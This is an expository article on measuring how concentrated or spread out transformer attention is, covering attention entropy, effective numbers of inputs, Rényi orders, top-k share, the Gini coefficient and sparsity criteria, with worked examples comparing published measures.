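# Measuring how concentrated or spread out transformer attention is

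## Attention weights, heads and what a concentration measure is asked to show

A transformer is a type of neural network used in most current language models and many image-recognition systems. Its central operation is attention. For each word of a text or patch of an image, the network computes weights over the available words or patches and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so more weight on one input means less on the others. Attention is concentrated when a few inputs hold nearly all the weight, and spread out when many inputs hold similar shares. Researchers use summary numbers to describe how concentrated attention is, mostly because a single text or image can produce millions of weights.

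### Tokens and patches

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors. For text, a tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English–German translation. Long or unusual words break into pieces. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Anthropic tool for inspecting attention, gives the examples of "interpretability", which becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776, which becomes "1" and "776". The network replaces each token with a learned vector and adds information about its position, because attention alone does not account for order.

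How a tokenizer splits words affects how concentrated attention appears. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and found that the tokenizer split about 8% of the words in their data. To convert attention between tokens into attention between words, they summed the weights going to the pieces of a word and averaged the weights coming from them. If "interpret" and "ability" each receive a weight of 0.3, for example, the whole word receives 0.6, so the same attention looks more concentrated when measured over words than over tokens.

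Images need a different first step. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and treated the patches like words. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. A learned linear map turns the list of pixel values in each patch into a vector. The rest of the model is an ordinary transformer, and the whole model is called a vision transformer.

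### From scores to weights

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel with separate learned parameters. A head computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It matches the query of one token against the keys of all available tokens to get the weights, and the values are what it passes on. For query $i$ and input $j$,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j ,$$

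where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The middle formula is the softmax function: exponentiate every score, then divide by the total. The weights that one query gives to all available inputs form an attention row.

In an invented example, the text is "The dog barked loudly", with one token per word, and the query comes from "loudly". The head has $d_k = 64$, the size Vaswani and colleagues used.

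| | The | dog | barked | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of query and key | 0 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| Score, after dividing by √64 = 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Exponential of the score | 1.00 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 0.37 |
| Weight, after dividing by 11.48 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The weights depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged, and a gap of 1 always makes one weight 2.72 times another. Multiplying the scores changes the gaps and therefore the weights. Without the division by 8, "barked" would get 0.9997 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because dot products tend to grow with the number of components, and they suspected that very large ones would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. A row can therefore be concentrated because one key fits the query much better than the rest,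 or because the query and key vectors have large norms.

The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer. BERT-base, GPT-2 small and ViT-Base each have twelve layers of twelve heads, or 144 heads in total.

### Rows, columns and masks

Stacking the rows of one head gives its attention matrix. Here is a matrix for the same four words. The bottom row is from the example, and the other rows are invented.

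| Query | The | dog | barked | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| barked | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0 |
| loudly | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| *Column mean* | *0.50* | *0.31* | *0.18* | *0.01* |

Each row of the attention matrix holds the weights one query gives to the inputs, which sum to 1. Each column holds the weights one input receives from all the queries. These have no fixed sum, and their mean is the input's incoming attention. In *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2021) index the matrix so that the weights sum to 1 over the first index, while most other papers sum over the second. A formula copied from one paper may therefore need its indices swapped before it works in code written for another.

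The zeros come from a causal mask. GPT-2 and similar models learn by predicting the next token, which would be pointless if later tokens were available. The mask therefore sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly 0. BERT and the vision transformer have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

Because of masking, the first row is always 1.00, whatever the head has learned. The first column receives weight from four queries and the last column from only one. Even if every query spread its weight evenly over the tokens available to it, "The" would have incoming attention of 0.52 and "loudly" 0.06. The 0.50 in the table is slightly less than an even spread would produce, although it looks like a strong pull towards the first word.

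### Special tokens and the residual stream

Some tokens stand for no word or patch. BERT's input begins with a [CLS] token, and a [SEP] token marks the end of each passage. BERT's training included predicting from the final vector of [CLS] whether the second of two passages actually followed the first. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adopted the CLS token for images. They placed it before the 196 patches, and a classifier labels the image from that token's final vector alone. With CLS included, each head has a 197 × 197 matrix, or 38,809 weights, and the 144 heads of the base model produce about 5.6 million weights for one image.

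Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, divide the attention matrix into four regions: CLS to itself, CLS to patches, patches to CLS, and patches to patches. The CLS row is of interest because it shows which patches feed directly into the vector that represents the image, but it is only one of the 197 rows in an average over the whole matrix. Two studies of the same model can report different concentration simply because one used the CLS row and the other used the patch rows.

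In a causal model, the first token is the only one that every query can attend to. It is often an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. [SEP] has a similar role in BERT. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, removed the first token from their analysis of GPT-2.

Information about a token can also move through the network without passing through attention, because each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for this running total of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. In the example, "loudly" gives itself a weight of only 0.03, but its own vector carries on past the head intact, so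 a low weight in one head is not evidence that the model has lost the token.

The residual stream also makes high weights harder to interpret, because after a few layers the vector at a position holds information from elsewhere in the text. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The weight was due to information about Zambia that an earlier head had copied to that position from the name of a Zambian charity, not to the word "a" itself. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

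### Four separate questions

People who call a head "focused" may mean that its queries use few inputs, that those inputs lie in a particular place, that other inputs go unused, or that the attended inputs matter to the output. These are separate claims that require different data.

Softmax gives every unmasked input some positive weight, so a single row of attention weights gives no exact count of the inputs a query uses. In the row for "loudly", all four words have non-zero weight, though two of them hold 0.88 of the total. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, a 2019 paper on translation, replaces softmax with a function that can produce exact zeros, so it can report the average number of tokens with non-zero weight. Attention entropy, which rises as weight spreads over more inputs, is the usual substitute for a count.

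No measure of concentration can show where the attended inputs are, because rearranging the weights within a row leaves the measure unchanged. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five that put more than half on the next token. All nine are concentrated, but telling the two groups apart requires the positions as well as the weights.

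Whether an input is left out depends on its column of attention weights across all the heads. Suppose 16 heads each concentrate on 12 of an image's 196 patches. If those 12 are the same for every head, the other 184 patches go almost unused, but if none overlap, the heads cover 192 patches between them. The rows could be equally concentrated in both cases. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, produced something close to this contrast. They started from DINOv2, a method for training vision transformers without labels, and averaged the attention maps of the last layer's 16 heads over a large set of photographs. Most heads concentrated around the centre of the image. They then added a training objective that tied selected heads to a randomly chosen box in each picture. After this training, the heads concentrated on different places, and their combined map covered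 a wider area.

Whether the attended inputs matter depends on things outside the attention matrix. A head sums value vectors multiplied by their weights, so a large weight on a vector near zero contributes almost nothing, and later layers may not use what the head adds. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) compared attention weights with head importance in translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They defined a head's "confidence" as its largest attention weight, averaged over tokens and excluding the end-of-sentence symbol, and separately estimated how much each head contributed to the model's prediction. The two measures agreed reasonably well. The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low confidence. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) similarly warns that low values in its entropy plots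 neither identify the attended content nor imply better performance.

### Where the measures came from and who uses them

Researchers measured attention this way before transformers. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, studied German–English translation systems built from recurrent networks, an earlier design that processes a sentence one word at a time. For each English word it produced, the system distributed weights over the German words. It often spread the weight over several German words where a human would have linked just one, and Ghader and Monz wanted to know whether this was an error. They measured "attention concentration" with entropy. Attention was concentrated for nouns and more spread out for verbs, yet the system predicted verbs better than nouns on average, so spread-out attention was evidently not a defect there.

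Three studies brought such measures to transformers in 2019. Clark and colleagues averaged entropy for each of BERT's 144 heads to separate focused heads from broad ones. Vig and Belinkov applied Ghader and Monz's entropy formula to GPT-2. They also measured attention distance, which is the average number of tokens between a query and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Voita and colleagues introduced the largest-weight measure. In 2021, Heo and colleagues applied entropy and distance to vision transformers, measuring distance across the image instead of along a sentence.

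Concentration measures are still commonly used for interpretation. HeadVis, for instance, plots a model's heads by computed metrics so that researchers can pick out extreme cases for closer study. The measures are also used for pruning, which removes heads to make a model smaller and reduce the compute it needs. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) chooses heads by combining attention entropy with an estimate of how much the model's error would rise without each one. It needs both because a concentrated head and a diffuse head can have similar estimated importance. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) sorts heads by how their entropy changes from query to query, to guide the efficient processing of long texts.

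*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the largest models track attention entropy and the largest attention score before softmax during training as signs of instability. These measurements can take a lot of computation because FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of attention, never builds the full attention matrix.

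The newest use is error detection, which aims to catch a language model's false statements from its internal state. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, look for spikes in entropy while a model works through a mathematics problem. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use the attention weight that collects on sinks.

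## Attention entropy and the effective number of inputs

Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of an attention row. It is the usual measure of how widely a query spreads its weight, and many other measures are variations on it. For query $i$ with weights $a_{ij}$ over $n$ available inputs,

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,\ln a_{ij} .$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. An input with zero weight adds nothing, by the convention that 0 ln 0 = 0. Entropy is 0 when one input has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, only when all *n* inputs have equal weight, so a high value means attention is spread out.

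In the earlier example, the query from "loudly" gave weights of 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 and 0.03 to the words of "The dog barked loudly". The entropy of that row is 0.95 nats, out of a possible ln 4 = 1.39. "Barked" has the largest weight but adds 0.29 nats to the total, less than the 0.34 from "dog", because −*a* ln *a* is greatest at a weight of about 0.37 and falls to 0 as the weight approaches 1. Entropy describes the row as a whole, and its separate terms don't show which input matters most.

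### Reading entropy as a number of inputs

An entropy of 0.95 nats is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it. Dividing by ln *n* gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.68 here. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of inputs, $e^{H}$, which runs from 1 to *n* and is 2.6 here. The row is as spread out as an equal split among 2.6 words would be. The effective number also doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, which is a common source of confusion. The same row has an entropy of 1.37 bits, and 2 to the power of 1.37 is again 2.6.

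Ecologists had this discussion decades ago, because they use the same formula to measure how evenly a population divides among species. Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives the example of a plague that wipes out 90% of a million equally common species. Shannon entropy falls by only 17%. If a community of four equally common species loses one of them, entropy falls by 21%, so the smaller loss looks worse. The exponential of entropy falls by 90% in the first case and 25% in the second, which matches the share of species lost.

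If an attention head goes from using all 196 patches of an image equally to using 98 of them equally, its entropy drops from 5.28 to 4.59 nats, or 13%, while the effective number of inputs halves. Halving the effective number always lowers entropy by 0.69 nats, from 196 to 98 or from 2 to 1. A difference in entropy therefore corresponds to a ratio between effective numbers of inputs, and a percentage change in entropy means very little.

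Normalised entropy is easy to misread as the fraction of inputs in use. A head that divides its weight equally among 14 of 196 patches has a normalised entropy of 0.5, although it uses only 7% of the image. If it divides its weight equally among 98 patches, half the image, the value is 0.87. Normalised entropy also changes with *n*, which makes it harder to compare inputs of different lengths.

Published entropies are easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of inputs. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 nats for LLaMA-8B, one of Meta's open language models, and 2.61 nats excluding the first token. These correspond to about 3.4 and 13.6 effective inputs, so excluding that one token raises the effective number by a factor of about four.

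Such conversions need care because the published figures are averages over layers and heads. The exponential of an average entropy is the geometric mean of the effective numbers, which is lower than their ordinary mean unless all the effective numbers are equal. For example, if one row uses a single input and another uses 100 equally, their average entropy is 2.30 nats, which converts to 10 inputs, while the ordinary mean is 50.5. A paper that reports effective numbers should therefore state whether the averaging came before or after the exponential.

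### Effective numbers of different orders

The exponential of Shannon entropy is only one way to turn a row into a number of inputs. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi introduced a family of entropies with an adjustable order *q*. Each has an exponential that also counts effective inputs:

$$H_q = \frac{1}{1-q}\,\ln \sum_j a_j^{\,q}, \qquad D_q = e^{H_q} = \Big(\sum_j a_j^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

Ecologists call $D_q$ a Hill number, after Mark Hill, who proposed it as a measure of diversity in 1973. For every order $q$, $D_q$ equals *n* when *n* inputs share all the attention equally, and it varies with $q$ only when their weights are unequal.

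At *q* = 1 the formula for $H_q$ becomes 0/0. Differentiating the numerator and denominator with respect to *q* gives the limit −Σ *a* ln *a*, which is Shannon entropy. At order 2, $D_2$ is the inverse of the sum of squared weights. As *q* grows without limit, the largest weight dominates the sum, and $D_q$ approaches the inverse of that weight. The "confidence" that Voita and colleagues measured in translation heads, an average of peak weights, therefore belongs to the same family as entropy. At order 0, $D_0$ is the number of inputs with non-zero weight.

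Two invented rows over ten inputs show how much the order can matter. Row A gives 0.5 to one input and splits the rest equally among the other nine, about 0.056 each. Row B gives 0.25 to each of four inputs and nothing to the other six.

| Order | Effective number | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count of non-zero weights | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | Exponential of Shannon entropy | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 / (sum of squared weights) | 3.6 | 4 |
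| Infinite | 1 / (peak weight) | 2 | 4 |

Row B is more concentrated than row A at order 1, but the ranking reverses at an order of about 1.74, so row A is more concentrated at order 2 and above.

Inverting the weights shows why. An input with a weight of 0.25 has an inverse weight of 4, the number of inputs that would each get that weight in an equal split. Each effective number is an average of the inverse weights in a row, with every input counted in proportion to its attention. In row A, half the attention goes to an input with an inverse weight of 2, and half goes to inputs with an inverse weight of 18. The four table entries for row A are the arithmetic mean of 2 and 18 (10), the geometric mean (6), the harmonic mean (3.6) and the minimum (2). In row B, every attended input has an inverse weight of 4, so all four entries are 4.

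Raising *q* therefore reduces the influence of small weights. The effective number never rises as the order increases, and it stays constant only if all the non-zero weights are equal. The effect is larger when the tail is long. If one input again gets 0.5 but 999 others share the rest, the order-1 number, which is based on Shannon entropy, rises to 63, so the row can look widely spread even though one token holds half the weight. The order-2 number is still just under 4, and the infinite-order number is still 2.

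Order 0 is useless for softmax rows because every unmasked input has some weight. If the six unused inputs in row B each had a weight of one millionth, order 0 would change from 4 to 10, while the other three numbers in the table would hardly change.

Reversals like the one between rows A and B can be common in ecological data. *Entropy and Diversity* cites counts of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. For at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site was more diverse depended on the order. The book recommends plotting $D_q$ against *q*, partly because a researcher who is free to choose the order can pick one that supports the desired conclusion. Plotting a full curve for every head is probably too much for most attention studies, but reporting both the order-1 number and the peak weight would reveal many of the reversals with almost no extra work.

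A low order is better for studying whether a head gathers small amounts from many inputs, and a high order for studying whether one input dominates. Some recent papers use orders other than 1. For example, Aizawa and Igaue (2026) try orders 2, 5 and 10 in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* so that sharp peaks count for more when they decide which patches to discard.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, use order 2 because they connect this entropy to how strongly a training step would alter an attention pattern. Under softmax, a small increase in the score of input *j* raises its weight at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$, and these rates add up to $1-\sum_j a_j^2$, which depends on the same squared weights as order 2 entropy. The total is 0 for a row with all its weight on one input, 0.72 for row A and 0.75 for row B. This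 is a reason to use order 2 when studying training, but it does not make order 2 the right choice for describing what a head reads.

### Similar names, different formulas

Entropy rises as attention spreads, so some papers invert it to get a score for focus. Others keep the name "entropy" but change what goes into the formula. Rows A and B are useful for checking what these measures compute.

Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, examine how heads in language models attend to images. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors, their "concentration score" is

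$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 N},$$

where *N* is the number of tokens. A higher score means narrower attention, and the stated range is 0 to 1. That range holds only if *H* also uses base-2 logarithms, but the printed formula for *H* has a plain "log", which in most numerical software means the natural logarithm. With natural logarithms, a perfectly even row would score 0.31 instead of 0. The ranking of rows of the same length would survive, because the mixed score is just 0.31 plus 0.69 times the correct one. The absolute values would not be comparable with those from another paper.

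The "attention focus index" of Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective*, is harder to interpret. They rescale each row so that its smallest weight becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. They describe the index as the information entropy of the rescaled row and read a larger value as attention to fewer patches, the opposite of the usual reading. However, the rescaled weights no longer sum to 1, so they are not a distribution, and the printed formula sums −log *p* instead of −*p* log *p*. With this formula, the index is infinite for every uneven row, because −log 0 is infinite, and undefined for a perfectly even row.

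Software might avoid the infinity by adding a small constant. With $10^{-12}$, row A would score 249 and row B 166. These scores mostly reflect how many inputs tie for the lowest weight, so a higher value does mean fewer attended patches, as Wu and colleagues say. Restoring the missing factor *p* would give 0 for both rows, since every rescaled weight in them is either 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues report that the heads of a 24-layer vision transformer quickly focus on a few patches in the earlier layers and broaden again in the later ones. If their code computed ordinary entropy, the same curve would mean that the heads quickly broaden in the earlier layers and focus again in the later ones.

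Measures based on squared weights also have names that are easy to confuse. The order-2 effective number, 1/Σ*a*², is called the "participation ratio" and rises as attention spreads. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) reports the "inverse participation ratio", Σ*a*² averaged over queries, which rises as attention concentrates. The names are consistent, but a reader who misses the word "inverse" will interpret the results backwards.

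Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, report an entropy and a "concentration", both computed over a whole attention matrix instead of a row. The entropy is a sum over all the matrix's entries, and the concentration is the square root of the sum of their squares. They interpret high concentration with low entropy as focus on a few tokens, and low concentration with high entropy as near-uniform averaging. The two measures have different orders, so they can disagree. For a head in which ten queries all have row A, the entropy is 17.9 and the concentration is 1.67. If the queries all have row B instead, the entropy is 13.9 and the concentration is 1.58. Row B is therefore more focused than row A by entropy but less focused by concentration. Xue and colleagues also rescale both measures between a minimum and a maximum, so a published 0 or 1 marks an end of the range they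 compared and does not mean that attention falls on one input or is split equally.

Researchers also differ in whether they average across heads before or after computing entropy. Aizawa and Igaue compute entropy for each head and then average the entropies. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of language models that learn to reason, averages the weights of all the heads in a layer and then computes the entropy. Suppose that 16 heads each put all their weight on a different token. Their average entropy is 0, which corresponds to one effective input. Averaging the weights first gives an equal split over 16 tokens, or 16 effective inputs. Averaging first never gives a lower entropy than averaging last, and a high value may come from heads that each focus sharply on different tokens.

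*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also defines several variants as robustness checks. One keeps only the *k* largest weights, rescales them to sum to 1 and takes their entropy. With *k* = 4, row A becomes one weight of 0.75 and three of 0.083, so its effective number is 2.3, while row B's stays at 4. Trimming the tail therefore makes row A the more concentrated of the two, reversing the order-1 result without changing *q*. Another variant keeps only the first 256 visible positions, so unlike ordinary entropy, it depends on where the weight lies.

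| Measure | A high value means | Row A | Row B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy, nats | Spread | 1.79 | 1.39 | B |
| Normalised entropy | Spread | 0.78 | 0.60 | B |
| Concentration score of Bi and colleagues, one log base | Focus | 0.22 | 0.40 | B |
| The same score, mixed log bases | Focus | 0.46 | 0.58 | B |
| Entropy of the top four weights, nats | Spread | 0.84 | 1.39 | A |
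| Inverse participation ratio | Focus | 0.28 | 0.25 | A |
| Focus index of Wu and colleagues, as printed | Focus | Infinite | Infinite | Neither |

Papers that normalise entropy may still divide by different maxima. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, remove the CLS token, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 and divide by the logarithm of the number of patches. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) divides by ln *i*, because in the causal models it covers, the query at position *i* can attend to only *i* tokens. This is the right maximum for the row, although at the first position both the entropy and the maximum are 0, so the ratio is undefined. Dividing every row by the logarithm of the full text length would make early tokens look focused because they have few tokens to attend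 to. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a row with evenly spread attention at position 4 would score 0.20 instead of 1.

### What entropy ignores

Like any measure of concentration, entropy stays the same when the weights in a row change places. If the query from "loudly" swapped two of its weights, giving 0.64 to "The" and 0.09 to "barked", the head would attend mostly to a different word, but the entropy would still be 0.95 nats. Ostmeier and colleagues treat this as an advantage because their measure needs no information about token order, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what a head does.

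Entropy also doesn't measure how far a head attends from the query. As Santiago Toledo and Martínez note, a low-entropy head in a vision transformer may attend to the patch next to the query or to one on the far side of the image. Likewise, a head that attends only to nearby patches may attend to one or many of them. They therefore measure average distance as well as entropy.

Entropy also doesn't depend on how similar the attended inputs are. *Entropy and Diversity* points out that an effective number gives the same value to a forest of ten equally common species of larch as to a forest of ten equally common but very different tree species. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which develops diversity measures that account for similarity, requires that merging two identical species leave the diversity unchanged. Ordinary effective numbers fail this requirement. In attention, two patches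 of the same blue sky count as two inputs, as do two pieces of a single word. If "interpret" and "ability" each receive 0.3 and another word receives 0.4, the effective number is 3.0, but it falls to 2.0 when the two pieces count as one word.

Finally, the formula doesn't include the value vectors. The input with a weight of 0.5 in row A adds 0.35 nats to the entropy however long its value vector is.

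## Top-k share, the Gini coefficient and cases where measures disagree

Entropy draws on every weight in an attention row. The top-k share uses only the *k* largest and adds them up. With the weights sorted so that $a_{(1)}$ is the largest,

$$T_k = \sum_{r=1}^{k} a_{(r)}, \qquad K_p = \min\{k : T_k \ge p\}.$$

$T_1$ is the peak weight. Conversely, $K_p$ is the number of inputs needed to reach a share *p* of the weight. Papers on faster attention use both the top-k share and $K_p$ under other names. *S-HPLB* (2026) calls the top-k share the "recovery ratio", and *SPARTA* (2026), a chip design for language models, calls the smallest set of inputs that reaches *p* a "top-p" selection.

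Rows A and B from the previous section show how much the top-*k* share depends on *k*. Row A gives a weight of 0.5 to one of ten inputs and about 0.056 to each of the others, while row B gives 0.25 to each of four inputs.

| | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Row B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

By top-*k* share, row A is more concentrated for *k* = 1 or 2, and row B is more concentrated from *k* = 3 onwards. Similarly, it takes one input to cover half the weight in row A and two in row B, but it takes nine inputs to cover 90% in row A and four in row B.

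### How many inputs hold most of the weight

In an early study, *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021) counted how many attention weights in each row it took to reach half the row's total. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that reads at most 512 tokens. In most heads, the average was below ten.

Long texts give much larger and more variable counts. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines "retrieval heads", which find relevant passages far back in a text. For a query retrieving a single planted fact, two tokens held 96.6% of the weight. A query from the word "Galápagos" in a long passage needed about 8,000 tokens to reach 90%. In a comparison with 35,483 tokens available, the top 2,048 held 64.2% of the weight, the top 4,096 77.6% and the top 16,384 93.8%. Reaching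 90% took 8,504 tokens, or 24% of the text.

Part of the gap between ten and 8,504 comes from the choice of *p*, because the last few tenths of the weight are usually the most thinly spread. In models with attention sinks, a row can reach a target of one half on the sink alone. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks hold 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B. A large count also doesn't mean that the model needs all those tokens, since *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) kept 98% of a model's accuracy on long texts with 0.8% of the keys.

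*ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of one head's attention weight fell on another head's top 1,024 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. The share was high outside the first layer. The heads mostly gave high weight to the same tokens but differed in how many of them they needed.

### The Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, compares every pair of weights. For a row of *n* weights that sum to 1,

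$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |a_i - a_j| .$$

The Gini coefficient G is 0 when all weights are equal and $1 - 1/n$ when one of the n inputs has all the weight. In row A, the two weights differ by 0.444 in the nine pairs that include the large weight and are equal in every other pair. Each pair appears twice in the sum, so G = 2 × 9 × 0.444 / 20 = 0.4. In row B, the weights differ by 0.25 in 24 pairs, so G = 2 × 24 × 0.25 / 20 = 0.6.

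The Lorenz curve shows the same quantity graphically. With the inputs sorted from smallest weight to largest, it plots the fraction of the total weight held by the inputs counted so far against the fraction of inputs counted. Equal weights give a diagonal line, and unequal weights give a curve that sags below it. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. For row A, the curve climbs in a straight line until 90% of the inputs hold 50% of the weight, then rises steeply to 100%. Row B's curve stays at zero for the first 60% of the inputs and then rises steadily. The top-k share is one minus the curve's height at the point where *n* − *k* inputs have been counted.

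A little algebra turns the coefficient into a number of inputs. If $\bar r$ is the average rank of an input, counting the largest weight as rank 1 and weighting each rank by its attention, then

$$n(1-G) = 2\bar r - 1 .$$

Row A has an average rank of 3.5 and row B has 2.5, so the formula gives 6 and 4. A row that spread its attention equally over 6 of the ten inputs would have the same Gini coefficient as row A, and one that spread it equally over 4 would match row B. $1-G$ is therefore a fraction of the available inputs, whereas the effective number from entropy is a count.

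The fraction is useful because Gini values for attention tend to cluster near 1, where meaningful differences can look negligible. *MAGIC* (Acharya, Oli et al., 2026) computed Gini coefficients for attention in medical models that answer questions about images. In one head of MedGemma, the coefficient for attention to the image averaged 0.963 for sound answers and 0.946 for hallucinated ones. These values correspond to an equal split over 3.7% of the entries for sound answers and 5.4% for hallucinated ones, nearly 1.5 times as many.

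### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria, four of which come from the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on incomes. "Sparsity" here means concentration, so a suitable measure must rise as a few entries hold more of the total. Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria.

The Hoyer index came second. It compares the sum of the entries with the square root of the sum of their squares:

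$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_j a_j \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1} .$$

It runs from 0 for equal weights to 1 for a single non-zero weight. For an attention row, it is the order-2 effective number on a different scale, because both depend only on *n* and the sum of the squared weights.

Entropy fails every criterion in Hurley and Rickard's table, but that result does not carry over to attention entropy because their version squares the entries first and rises with spread. The last two columns below show the results for ordinary attention entropy, reversed so that it rises with concentration, with each altered row rescaled to sum to 1.

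| Criterion | Change to the row | Sparsity should | Gini | Hoyer | −H | 1 − H/ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some weight from a larger entry to a smaller one | Fall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same number | Stay the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every entry | Fall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning | Append an exact copy of the row | Stay the same | Yes | No | No | No |
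| Bill Gates | Keep enlarging one entry that is already large enough | Rise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Babies | Append entries of zero | Rise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The Robin Hood criterion covers only transfers that leave the richer entry still richer than the poorer one. The Hoyer index and normalised entropy fail the Babies criterion in one minor case. When a row has all its weight on one input, both measures are already at their maximum and cannot rise. Otherwise, normalised entropy meets the same five criteria as the Hoyer index.

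Cloning is the criterion most open to dispute, and Hurley and Rickard themselves call it "somewhat controversial". For attention, it is like cutting every patch of an image in two and dividing its weight equally between the halves. The head still uses the same fraction of the image but twice as many patches, so a measure of the fraction should stay the same and a count of patches should double.

The choice also determines how a measure treats unused inputs. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also rise when zeros are added. Someone who wants a measure to ignore unused inputs therefore has to give up Cloning, which entropy doesn't satisfy.

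### Why the measures disagree about rows A and B

The Gini coefficient and the Hoyer index both meet all the criteria when the number of inputs is fixed, yet they rank rows A and B in opposite orders. The table also shows the effect of adding 90 inputs with zero weight to each row.

| Measure | A | B | More concentrated | A + 90 zeros | B + 90 zeros | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
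| Top-1 share | 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 0.50 | 0.25 | A |
| Top-4 share | 0.67 | 1.00 | B | 0.67 | 1.00 | B |
| Shannon entropy, nats | 1.79 | 1.39 | B | 1.79 | 1.39 | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.60 | B | 0.94 | 0.96 | B |
| Hoyer index | 0.58 | 0.54 | A | 0.90 | 0.89 | A |
| Inputs above 1.5 times the mean | 1 | 4 | A | 10 | 4 | B |

The measures disagree because the Lorenz curves of A and B cross. If one curve lay below the other everywhere, a series of Robin Hood transfers could turn the more concentrated row into the less concentrated one, and every measure that meets the Robin Hood criterion would agree. The curves cross where the 77% of inputs with the smallest weights hold 43% of the total weight. Row B is more unequal to the left of that point, among the small weights, and row A is more unequal to the right, among the large ones.

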